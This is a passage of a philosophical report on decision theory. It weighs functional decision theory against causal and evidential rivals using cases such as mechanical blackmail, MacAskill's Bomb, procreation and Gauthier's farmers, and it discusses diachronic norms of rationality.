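Even if FDT wins every fair problem on average, an agent may know that she is not in an average position. Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case is a good test. In it, a blackmailer can run a program that publishes a victim's secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Exposure would cost each of them $1,000,000, so the blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

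Refusing is the better policy as long as she mistakes fewer than 0.1% of refusers for payers. With an error rate of 0.09%, the results for two groups of 10,000 people would be about as follows:

| | People blackmailed | Loss to each of them | Average loss across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusers | 9 | $1,000,000 | $900 |
| Payers | 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The refusers do better as a group, but nine of them have received blackmail letters. Each can infer from her own intention to refuse that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Paying would save her $999,000, but Yudkowsky and Soares say she should still refuse because being the kind of agent who refuses is advantageous.

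Success on average is usually a good reason to do something because it is evidence about your own case. If penicillin cures most people with your infection, it will probably cure you. But if you know you are allergic to it, the other patients' recoveries give you no reason to take it. The nine refusers seem to be in the allergic patient's position, since they know the policy has failed in their case.

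A defender of FDT can point out that doctors can improve their policy by adding "unless the patient is allergic" without making the other patients worse off, but the refusers cannot add "unless I am blackmailed", because the blackmailer predicts exactly what they would do if blackmailed. With that exception, all 10,000 would be payers. This explains why the best policy has to include a losing case, but it does not yet give someone in that case a reason to follow the policy, because the people who benefit from her refusal are the other 9,991, or versions of herself who never got a letter.

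Conditioning first, the method that favours paying the hitchhiker's driver, favours paying the blackmailer here. Whether the blackmailer would mistake this victim for a payer is a background fact that does not depend on her output. If she is certain that she will refuse, she can infer from the letter that the blackmailer would make that mistake. She then supposes each output in turn and finds that she is blackmailed either way, so she should pay. At an error rate of 0.09%, conditioning first favours refusing only if, before the letter came, she was less than about 10% confident that she would refuse. The advice to refuse when she knows the prediction was wrong therefore relies on the whole fifth premise, as did the advice to pay the stranger with the coin.

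Schwarz makes the recommendation harder to accept by lowering the demand to $1. He specifies that the victim will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anyone. One commenter objects that followers of FDT will pay if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agrees, and this is true for any given error rate. But if exposure costs $1,000,000, FDT's followers will still refuse to pay $1 whenever the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million.

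### Bomb

MacAskill's case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the losing outcome much worse. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb, and taking it means slowly burning to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another predictor.

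FDT recommends Left. Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000, the figure used in the blog post *Defending Functional Decision Theory*. By the prior, an output of "Right" costs $100, while an output of "Left" costs $1,000,000 times a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance, or a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. "Right" would be better only if she valued her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

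MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. One commenter notes that if the simulation saw an empty box, it was responding to a different input, and an agent who sees a bomb can take Right without contradicting updateless theories. Schmied specifies that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, and FDT still recommends Left in that version.

The same commenter points out that if the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent may not know whether she is the simulation. A purely selfish agent would then take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and she loses nothing by taking Right if she is a simulation that ends when she chooses. The commenter concludes that UDT does not suit such selfish people, since its followers have to care about their copies.

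An actual person should probably take Right under FDT as well. If her life is worth $1,000,000, outputting "Left" is better only if doing so would leave less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bomb. Someone who found such a note could easily assign a higher probability than that to somebody having invented the story and planted a bomb regardless. This makes the advice less alarming in practice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who can stipulate that she knows the story is true.

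Defenders give two main replies. The first is that agents who take Left almost never see a bomb. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* weighs one horrible death against almost a trillion trillion occasions on which an FDT agent saves $100, and concludes that FDT wins. (Its count of the successes is missing a digit, so it is a tenth of the correct number.) The post also compares knowing about the bomb to the traveller's knowing that she is already in town, which defenders of FDT think gives her no reason to keep the money.

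The comparison holds for FDT's formula, but the two agents are in very different positions. Out of every 100 travellers who would pay, about 99 reach the city, and each of them was rescued because of her policy. The agent who sees the bomb and is about to take Left has only her policy's expected saving, which she will not receive. The rarity of her position also does not help her decide what to do. If anything, it should make her suspect that she will take Right, because nearly everyone who sees a bomb does.

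The second reply is that judging the choice from inside the rare case already assumes the rival standard. Demski compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do across everything that could happen to them. MacAskill describes the scene after the agent has read the note, but he also mentions the predictor's failure rate, which brings the other possibilities back in.

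The gambler's bet was rational when he placed it, and he cannot take it back. The agent in front of the boxes has not yet chosen, so she is more like a gambler who sees the dice land before being asked whether to bet. Demski could answer that nobody would offer such favourable odds to a gambler who could withdraw after losing. This repeats the point about exceptions to the refusers' policy. It explains why the policy is good but does not show that the person who loses by it has a reason to follow it.

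### Procreation

In Schwarz's other case, the agent's policy is supposed to secure her existence, which she already has. She is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make her miserable. She has reason to think that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably never have existed. Since she would rather exist miserably than not at all, FDT tells her to have children. A follower of CDT in her position has no children and lives much better.

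*Defending Functional Decision Theory* puts numbers on this. A life without children is worth $1,000,000, a life with them $100,000, and non-existence nothing. If the father's choice matches hers 99% of the time, having children is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 by the prior, and not having them is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A follower of CDT takes her existence as given and gets $1,000,000. (The post gives the difference between the theories as $990,000, but on these figures it is $901,000.)

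The post replies that the comparison is unfair because the father follows FDT in both versions, so only an FDT follower's existence depends on her own output. It proposes a version in which the father used the same procedure as the child. FDT followers then live miserably, while CDT followers almost certainly never exist. One reader objects that the agent does exist, and that it is unclear why she should care how many possible histories she exists in.

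Some of Schwarz's commenters argue that the case is impossible. If the father had the same reason to have children, so did his own father, and so on back to some first follower of FDT. That person's existence didn't depend on the choice, and he would have stayed childless. Schwarz answers that the agent only needs reason to believe that her father was in her position.

The case can be consistent even if everyone's beliefs are reasonable. Suppose that twenty successive generations face the choice and nobody knows her place in the line. Each person can be 95% confident that she is not the first. For a follower of FDT, having children is worth $100,000 and remaining childless is worth 5% × $1,000,000 = $50,000. Every generation of a family that follows FDT therefore has children. In a family that follows CDT, the first person has none, and the line ends with her.

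The FDT family contains twenty lives worth $100,000 each, or $2,000,000 in total. The CDT family contains one life worth $1,000,000. FDT therefore does twice as well in total, but CDT does ten times as well on average. Which theory is more successful depends on which measure we use, and the word "utility" does not settle that choice. Once alive, every member of the FDT family would gain $900,000 by remaining childless.

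### Whether each side begs the question

MacAskill supports his verdict on Bomb with Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle that sounds undeniable. If an agent is certain what situation she is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. Anyone choosing between $1 and $100 obeys this principle, including followers of FDT, because using the prior makes no difference to everyday choices like this one. Such choices therefore cannot support the principle against FDT. In cases where the prior does make a difference, accepting Guaranteed Payoffs just means denying that an agent should use it.

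The argument from utility is circular in a similar way. Demski says the relevant measure is expected utility under the decision problem's prior, and by that measure the agent who refuses blackmail does best. MacAskill observes that followers of CDT also claim to maximise expected utility when they take both boxes, and that the disagreement is about what "expected utility" should mean. Schwarz would compare theories by how well they handle a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and on that test selfish followers of CDT generally win. He concedes that he cannot prove his test is better, and that neither side can establish its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises.

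Demski thinks the two sides are not quite even, because followers of CDT and EDT would often choose FDT for later problems if they could, while followers of FDT would keep it. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that followers of FDT would not always keep it. Someone who knew she was about to enter certain games would switch to UDT, because FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it lets her update on what she learns. A correction to the post says that the objection may not apply to the version of FDT that selects policies. Either way, a defender of momentary agents need not expect a theory to recommend itself for future problems.

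A better example for the success argument would be one in which the agent does badly by her own present beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one based on the appointment with Death, in which Death has perfectly predicted which city the agent will be in. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give her a 50% chance of a life worth $1,000,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of CDT refuses the coin. She is sure that she will die, but when she compares the cities she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she acts as though she already had at least an even chance of surviving.

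The argument does not need the fifth premise here, because no observation has told her that she is in a losing case. If CDT does give this advice, the case is good evidence that she should let a prediction vary with her choice. Schwarz says that most defenders of CDT would deny that CDT goes wrong in such cases. A follower of EDT would also buy the coin, so the case does not favour FDT over EDT or show that anyone should refuse a blackmailer whose letter has already arrived.

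### The act, the disposition and the choice to acquire it

Much of the disagreement comes from using "rational" for an act, a disposition to perform it and a decision to acquire that disposition. These three can differ in value in a single case. Suppose that in mechanical blackmail with an error rate of 0.09%, a hypnotist offers, for $150, to turn a payer into a refuser before the blackmailer makes her prediction.

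| What we evaluate | Refusing | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| The act, by its effects once the letter has arrived | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| The disposition, if the agent already has it when the blackmailer predicts | −$900 | −$1,000 |
| The choice to acquire it for $150, against remaining a payer | −$1,050 | −$1,000 |

It is better to be a refuser, but not worth $150 to become one, and once the letter arrives it is better to pay. These claims are consistent. If the hypnotist charged $50, a payer would have an ordinary causal reason to accept, and a momentary agent could act on it. She would be changing what a later self will do, as the traveller in the desert could with Carlsmith's bomb. If the hypnosis worked, it would explain her later refusal without making it rational.

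MacAskill recommends using CDT to evaluate acts, dispositions and everything else separately. On this view, it can be right to be a cooperator and still right to defect in a particular prisoner's dilemma. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a blog post critical of FDT, says that decision theories are only about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions to have or how to program a machine. One reader calls this defining one's way to victory. The complaint is fair if the post is meant to settle the dispute by definition, but the distinction is still useful because the numbers in the table differ whatever we call a decision theory.

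The success argument supports the disposition most directly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, parents hope their beloved daughter has a trait that will serve her well in problems she has not yet faced. Even this support depends on the world she lives in. MacAskill notes that he would want her to follow anything but FDT in a world where people burned FDT's followers at the stake. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, an online post, makes the same point with roving bands who beat up FDT's followers. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude both worlds as unfair, but a parent choosing a trait for a child has to take such punishments into account.

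The argument also doesn't show that the disposition has to come from FDT. Schwarz suggests that someone who follows CDT but has a strong sense of pride will refuse blackmail too. In the mechanical case, the victim would have to be proud enough to value defying the blackmailer at more than $999,000. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objects that this is like repairing a bad chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The objection works against a claim that CDT handles the original problem, because changing what the agent values changes the problem. But if we only want an agent whom blackmailers leave alone, pride may do as well as a new decision theory.

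To get from a successful disposition to a reason for the act, a defender of FDT also needs to evaluate the output of the agent's algorithm for her present input. Demski points out that MacAskill's own approach allows this, and that "Left" can be the best output for the Bomb problem even if taking Left is the worst act. If the agent settles that output by deciding, as the second premise has it, she cannot choose the better output and also perform the better act. Success on average does not settle which evaluation should guide her, because it is the reason for favouring the output only if she should already be ranking her options by the prior.

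## Accounts that bind a person across time

Most people who think the traveller should pay would say it is because she agreed to, and would not mention her decision algorithm. Some philosophers have developed this thought into theories on which a plan that was worth adopting gives a person a reason to carry it out later. If one of these theories is right, the traveller has a simpler reason to pay than the six-premise argument gives her. But that argument's first premise is then false, because what she ought to do now depends directly on what she did before.

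### Resolute choice and sincere assurances

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out one such theory, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person follows through on her plans even when, in Schmied's summary, they have become "locally harmful". In the desert, the traveller's best available plan is to pay on arrival. In the city, she pays because that is her plan, although she would keep the money if she decided afresh. Stated this simply, the view places no limit on how harmful a plan may become, and it provides no guidance for someone who never made a plan.

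In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends a similar view with explicit limits. His main example, adapted from David Hume, involves two farmers. One needs help with her harvest next week, and her neighbour will need help the week after. Both do better if they harvest together. But she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, and she cares nothing for her neighbour, so once he has helped her, helping him would only make her worse off. If she knows she will see no reason to return his help, she cannot sincerely assure him that she will. He is a good judge of sincerity, so she would harvest alone.

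This is the hitchhiker's problem with lower stakes. Gauthier thinks the farmer goes wrong by judging single acts instead of whole courses of action. The best course she can choose is to give a sincere assurance and then honour it. She would do even better to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but she cannot choose that course, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it. When her neighbour's crops are ready, her reason to help is that helping is part of the best course she could have chosen.

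Gauthier applies the same reasoning to the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you $1,000,000 at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Gauthier says you should form the intention and then drink. He points out that you would happily spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth if that were the only way to convince the scholar, and simply making up your mind is easier. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point about precommitment.

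Gauthier considers an opponent who accepts that it is rational to make up your mind to drink the toxin, but says that drinking it is still irrational. On this view, the farmer should try to convince herself that she will have a reason to help, even though she won't. Gauthier replies with a different test, on which an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. He admits that his opponent's position is consistent, but objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim when another account is available.

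Like the argument that followers of FDT end up with more utility, this reply moves from the success of a method to the rationality of each act it recommends. The farmer can agree that her way of deliberating got her harvest in and still ask why she should use it now. Gauthier, unlike followers of FDT, can answer that she gave an assurance. But this answer violates Hedden's principle of Synchronicity. Two farmers could have the same present beliefs even if one gave an assurance and the other only seems to remember giving one, yet only the first would have an earlier act to honour.

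### When a commitment turns out badly

Gauthier once held a stronger view, that it is rational to carry out any intention it was rational to form, as long as things turn out as you foresaw. Parfit (2001) attacks this view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with a story about two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. The first makes himself someone who always carries out his threats, hoping to enslave the second. The second's only defence is to become someone who always ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it is rational for the second to refuse and die. Gauthier accepted this conclusion for a time but later gave it up.

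*Assure and Threaten* adds the condition that you should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had made no commitment. This separates assurances from threats. Suppose the farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if her neighbour stops helping with it, and he stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave her with a ruined lane, which is worse for her than maintaining it alone. A threat's failure is evidence that making it was a mistake, whereas someone who has to honour an assurance usually has to because it worked.

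The condition also rules out some assurances. Gauthier imagines that exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An assurance to help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to her, so she would like to give one. But if she is unlucky, honouring it leaves her with nothing instead of 5, and by Gauthier's condition she should not honour it. The only promise she can sincerely make is therefore to help if she is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her neighbour. He gets 9 by refusing to help her, so he refuses.

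Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, because the commitment is worth making before the toss and costs money only after a bad result. The table applies Gauthier's condition to that case and three others, assuming the agent committed beforehand to the act FDT recommends. The blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of refusers, as before.

| | Result of carrying out the commitment | Expected result of having made none | Gauthier's condition | FDT |
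|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in the city | −$1,000 | −$990,000 | Pay | Pay |
| Stranger's coin, after tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse | Pay |
| Mechanical blackmail, after the letter | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 | Pay | Refuse |
| Bomb, after seeing the bomb | Death | −$100 | Take Right | Take Left |

Someone who was confident of acting as FDT recommends reaches the same four verdicts if she first conditions on her observation and then supposes different outputs. Both methods use what she has learned about her luck, and both still allow that she might not have been rescued.

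Gauthier's later theory lets people adopt general policies and judge each policy as a whole, so MacIntosh (2022), who criticises both versions of the theory, slightly oversimplifies in describing the later one as allowing only assurances. A firm may retaliate at a loss against a competitor's price cut if its policy of retaliating leaves it better off overall. Likewise, someone who expected to meet the stranger many times could pay him after tails, since her winnings would cover the payments. A policy of refusing blackmail would need a much longer run, protecting her from more than 1,000 blackmailers, because one exposure is as bad for her as paying 1,000 of them. No policy could justify taking the box with the bomb, because the loss would exceed anything the policy could ever gain. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats for the same reason.

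He accepts that some commitments are therefore worth making, but that a rational person can't make them sincerely. Such a person would still sometimes need a contract, or a bomb strapped to her arm, to bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares say a follower of FDT never needs such devices.

### Schmied's general commitment

In a post from 2023 or later, Schmied criticises Gauthier's and McClennen's theories for leaving out situations that nobody anticipated. Schmied's general resolution, the "great commitment", is meant to cover them all. On this proposal, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" is about how to make your future selves choose irrationally when that is to your advantage. Schmied thinks the proposal fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside.

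A commitment's effect on later action depends on whether it takes hold. Schmied describes it as a psychological change, like telling yourself to get up early and then finding that you do. In Schmied's version of Bomb, the agent reaches for the safe box but cannot take it, because she could never live with betraying her past self. If the change is that deep, it works like Carlsmith's bomb and needs no diachronic norm, because the later self acts on the aims she now has. But if the change wears off and the traveller reaches the city feeling no loyalty to anyone, Schmied would need a norm requiring her to honour a resolution she no longer feels in order to call her irrational for keeping the money, and commitment theory does not include one.

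The timing also matters if the driver rescues a follower of CDT by mistake and she makes the great commitment in his car. Read literally, the commitment now requires her to pay, because it would have been good to have precommitted to paying. If she had come to accept FDT instead, she would keep the money. Schmied claims that the two theories give the same advice in practice, on the grounds that nobody has been predicting people closely enough to tell someone who will make the commitment from someone who will adopt FDT. That may be true of real people, but it does not cover this traveller, because the driver judged her before she had done either.

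Several readers tested the idea in the comments:

- Wei Dai objected to conceding the word "rational". He would rather look for an account on which people should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that winning people over with a compromise would leave them with a more confused concept.
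- Another reader proposed that you need only imagine having made the commitment at some time before you learned that you faced the problem. In the case of the termite letter, that means before the letter arrived, but not before the termites did.
- A third asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 whenever he had to split $10 with someone who could reject the offer.
- One reader objected to the claim that followers of FDT change the past, and cited Carlsmith's discussion of the point.

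The great commitment settles little by itself, as the question about the $10 shows. Demanding $9 is a good policy against people who give in but a bad one against people who have also committed themselves to demanding $9. The proposal to imagine a commitment matters more here because it removes the need to have made one. But an imagined commitment does not bind anyone, so a person who acts on one needs a present reason to do so. A defender of FDT would say that the six-premise argument provides this reason.

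### Evidence for norms across time

The first premise might be false even if these theories of commitment fail. Most recent arguments for diachronic norms concern belief. Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, imagines a man with firm views on whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them, then unintentionally discards it. He no longer has any beliefs about the study, and his confidence returns to what it was. His opinions may fit the evidence he has at each moment. Yet discarding evidence is a textbook case of irrationality, and the irrationality seems to lie entirely in how his beliefs at different times relate to each other.

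Carr also describes someone whose beliefs are completely replaced every minute. When asked where she is from, she says Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. At every instant her beliefs are coherent and fit her current experiences. Carr thinks she is plainly doing worse than someone whose beliefs are stable, and that this is enough to establish a diachronic norm, whether or not we call her irrational.

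Hedden could say that neither person can be expected to use evidence they no longer have. Carr replies that a person can be blameless without being ideally rational. A man who cannot stop believing contradictions may be doing his best, but his beliefs are still defective. Carr compares the norms of rationality to traffic laws, which require drivers to avoid speeding tickets and to pay any they get. Similarly, we should be coherent both at a time and over time, but if we cannot manage both, we should at least meet the synchronic norms, which require coherence at a time.

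Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that Hedden's case for time-slice rationality has a gap like the one in Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno observed that an arrow does not move at any single instant and concluded that it never moves. Hedden argues that the attitudes you ought to have at any instant depend only on your mental state at that instant. Podgorski is willing to grant this, but it does not follow that rationality concerns only instants. Disobeying a police officer's order not to move takes an interval of time. Podgorski thinks some rational requirements are similar and apply to processes such as reasoning.

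He supports this with a story about lightning. One woman acquires some evidence and reasons from it to a new belief. A second woman starts the same reasoning, but halfway through, lightning strikes her and she forgets the evidence. Elsewhere, lightning leaves a third woman's brain exactly as if she were halfway through that reasoning, and she finishes it. The second woman's mental states before the strike, followed by the third woman's after it, form the same sequence as the first woman's. But only the first woman formed a belief in response to her evidence, and that seems to matter to whether the belief was formed rationally.

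Podgorski also questions Hedden's explanation of why Fickle Frank should not keep changing his mind. Hedden's explanation was that Frank has the same evidence at breakfast and at lunch. If Frank's evidence includes his beliefs, it changes whenever they do. If it includes only his present experiences, it is too limited to support most of what anyone believes. Carr makes the same point about the woman from Orlando. Hedden therefore needs an account on which Frank's evidence stays the same while his beliefs change, and it is not obvious that he can give one without referring to Frank's past.

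These are good reasons to doubt that all rational requirements are synchronic. Podgorski's argument also applies to the traveller, because her reasoning at the cash machine has five steps and takes time. No one runs a decision algorithm in a single instant. A defender of the six-premise argument should therefore weaken the first premise to say that nothing the traveller did or decided before she began deliberating in the city binds her now. This version allows norms on how she reasons from one step to the next. It is also compatible with Carr's norm, which requires her not to lose the evidence that she is safe, because she can keep that evidence while ranking her options by probabilities that leave it out. Carr also says that norms of this kind govern states of belief and not actions, so they do not determine what she should do with her $1,000.

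### Filling in plans and telling stories

Norms about plans are closer to the traveller's situation. In *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, Snedegar (2017) argues that a theory of rationality should include at least one diachronic norm for reasoning, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. Someone who has decided to visit Paris in June has to work out at some point how to get there. If she never did, she would seem to be reasoning badly, even if at each moment she could still leave it until later. Snedegar also explores a synchronic account of this.

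If the traveller has decided to pay but not which cash machine to use, such a norm requires her to pick one. It does not require her to keep the plan, and she could also satisfy it by dropping the plan. A requirement to keep it would have to come from what Bratman (2016) calls a norm of plan stability. He classes this norm as diachronic, unlike the synchronic norms that a person's plans should be consistent and should include the means to her ends. According to a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that you need a special reason to give up a plan. The traveller might well have one, since she is already safe and would lose $1,000 by paying and gain nothing. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the toxin puzzle, so accepting that plans have some authority over time does not commit anyone to Gauthier's advice.

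Doody traces the appearance of such norms to people's concern for the stories others could tell about them. He compares two game shows. In each, you put a $50 voucher in one of two boxes and then choose a box to take home. In the first, you put the voucher in with a beach holiday, suddenly come to prefer skiing, and take the other box, which holds a skiing holiday. In the second, you want a ranch holiday, and everyone knows there is a five-in-six chance that it is in box B. You put the voucher in box B, learn that the ranch holiday is in box A, and take box A. In both cases you miss out on $50 that you could have had with the holiday you chose, but only the first sequence seems irrational.

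Doody's explanation is that in the first game you could have hidden your mistake by taking the beach holiday, because nobody else can see that your preferences have changed. In the second, the audience knows you lost a bet whatever you do next. He suggests that people want a flattering story about themselves for its own sake because they depend on cooperation. Someone who passes up a chance to hide a failure acts against a desire they have at that moment, so the fault is synchronic.

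This explains the difference between the games better than a general ban on changing your mind would. It applies less neatly to the traveller, since keeping the money leaves her better off and she has no loss to hide, though she might want to hide that she is a bad partner in deals. Doody also warns against fully trusting our intuitions about imaginary agents who care only about money, because we are used to judging people who care about much else. If he is right, the feeling that the traveller should pay may come from treating her as an ordinary person who would be ashamed not to. That feeling would then be weak evidence for both Gauthier's view and FDT.

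### A prediction without a plan, and a plan without a prediction

In the hitchhiker's problem, the traveller has a plan to pay, and the driver's judgement of her depended on what she would do. Two cases constructed for this report separate these features.

In the first, an engineer is going to build an adult woman from a blueprint that specifies her beliefs and aims. She will care only about money. Before he starts, a predictor studies the blueprint to predict whether she would hand over $1,000 if she found $1,000,000 in her bank account. The predictor is 99% accurate, and puts the million there if and only if it predicts that she would pay. The engineer builds her either way. A moment after she comes into existence, she knows all this, sees the million in her account, and someone asks her for the $1,000.

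The momentary agent has never made a plan, given an assurance or resolved to do anything. Resolute choice and Gauthier's theory therefore give her no reason to pay, and neither does commitment theory, since she has had no time to make the great commitment. Even if the engineer designed her to pay, a norm of keeping her own plans could not require her to carry out his. But the predictor's forecast depended on the output she is now choosing. By the prior, "pay" is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 and "refuse" is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so a follower of FDT pays. The difference of $979,010 is the same as what being a payer was worth to the traveller in the desert.

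In the second case, a driver has a device that detects whether a passenger currently plans to pay him. He takes everyone who plans to pay, without predicting whether they will follow through. The traveller is a trusting person who makes plans without asking whether she will carry them out. She plans to pay, and would have planned to pay no matter what she was going to do on arrival. The device detects her plan, and the driver takes her to the city.

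This time she has a plan that saved her life, but neither she nor the driver predicted her choice in a way that depended on it. If her output were "refuse", she would still have had the plan and been rescued. A follower of FDT therefore keeps the $1,000. A resolute person pays. A follower of Gauthier also pays, because paying leaves her far better off than if she had given no sincere assurance. The great commitment does not require her to pay, since binding herself in advance would have cost her $1,000 and added nothing to what her plan already secured.

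| | Woman built from the blueprint | Traveller with the unpredicted plan |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | Pay | Keep the money |
| Resolute choice | No reason to pay | Pay |
| Gauthier | No reason to pay | Pay |
| Commitment theory | No reason to pay | Keep the money |

FDT's followers pay in the first case and refuse in the second. A hidden norm of keeping one's plans would give them a reason to pay only in the second, so FDT's advice does not come from such a norm. This makes FDT easier to combine with the first premise, but it also removes some of the theory's support. Many people who think the hitchhiker should pay will see no reason for the newly built woman to give away $1,000. If so, their intuition about the hitchhiker was probably about her promise, which matters in FDT only as something for the driver to judge.

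An argument for paying could still depend on a diachronic norm through its choice of prior. The newly built woman does not need such a norm to justify paying. As long as she does not already expect to refuse, she can condition on her evidence first and still conclude that her account would probably be empty if her output were "refuse". The case is harder for the person whom a machine created after the stranger's coin landed tails. A defender of FDT who wants her to pay must give her a reason to weigh heads at 50% that does not appeal to a past she never had.
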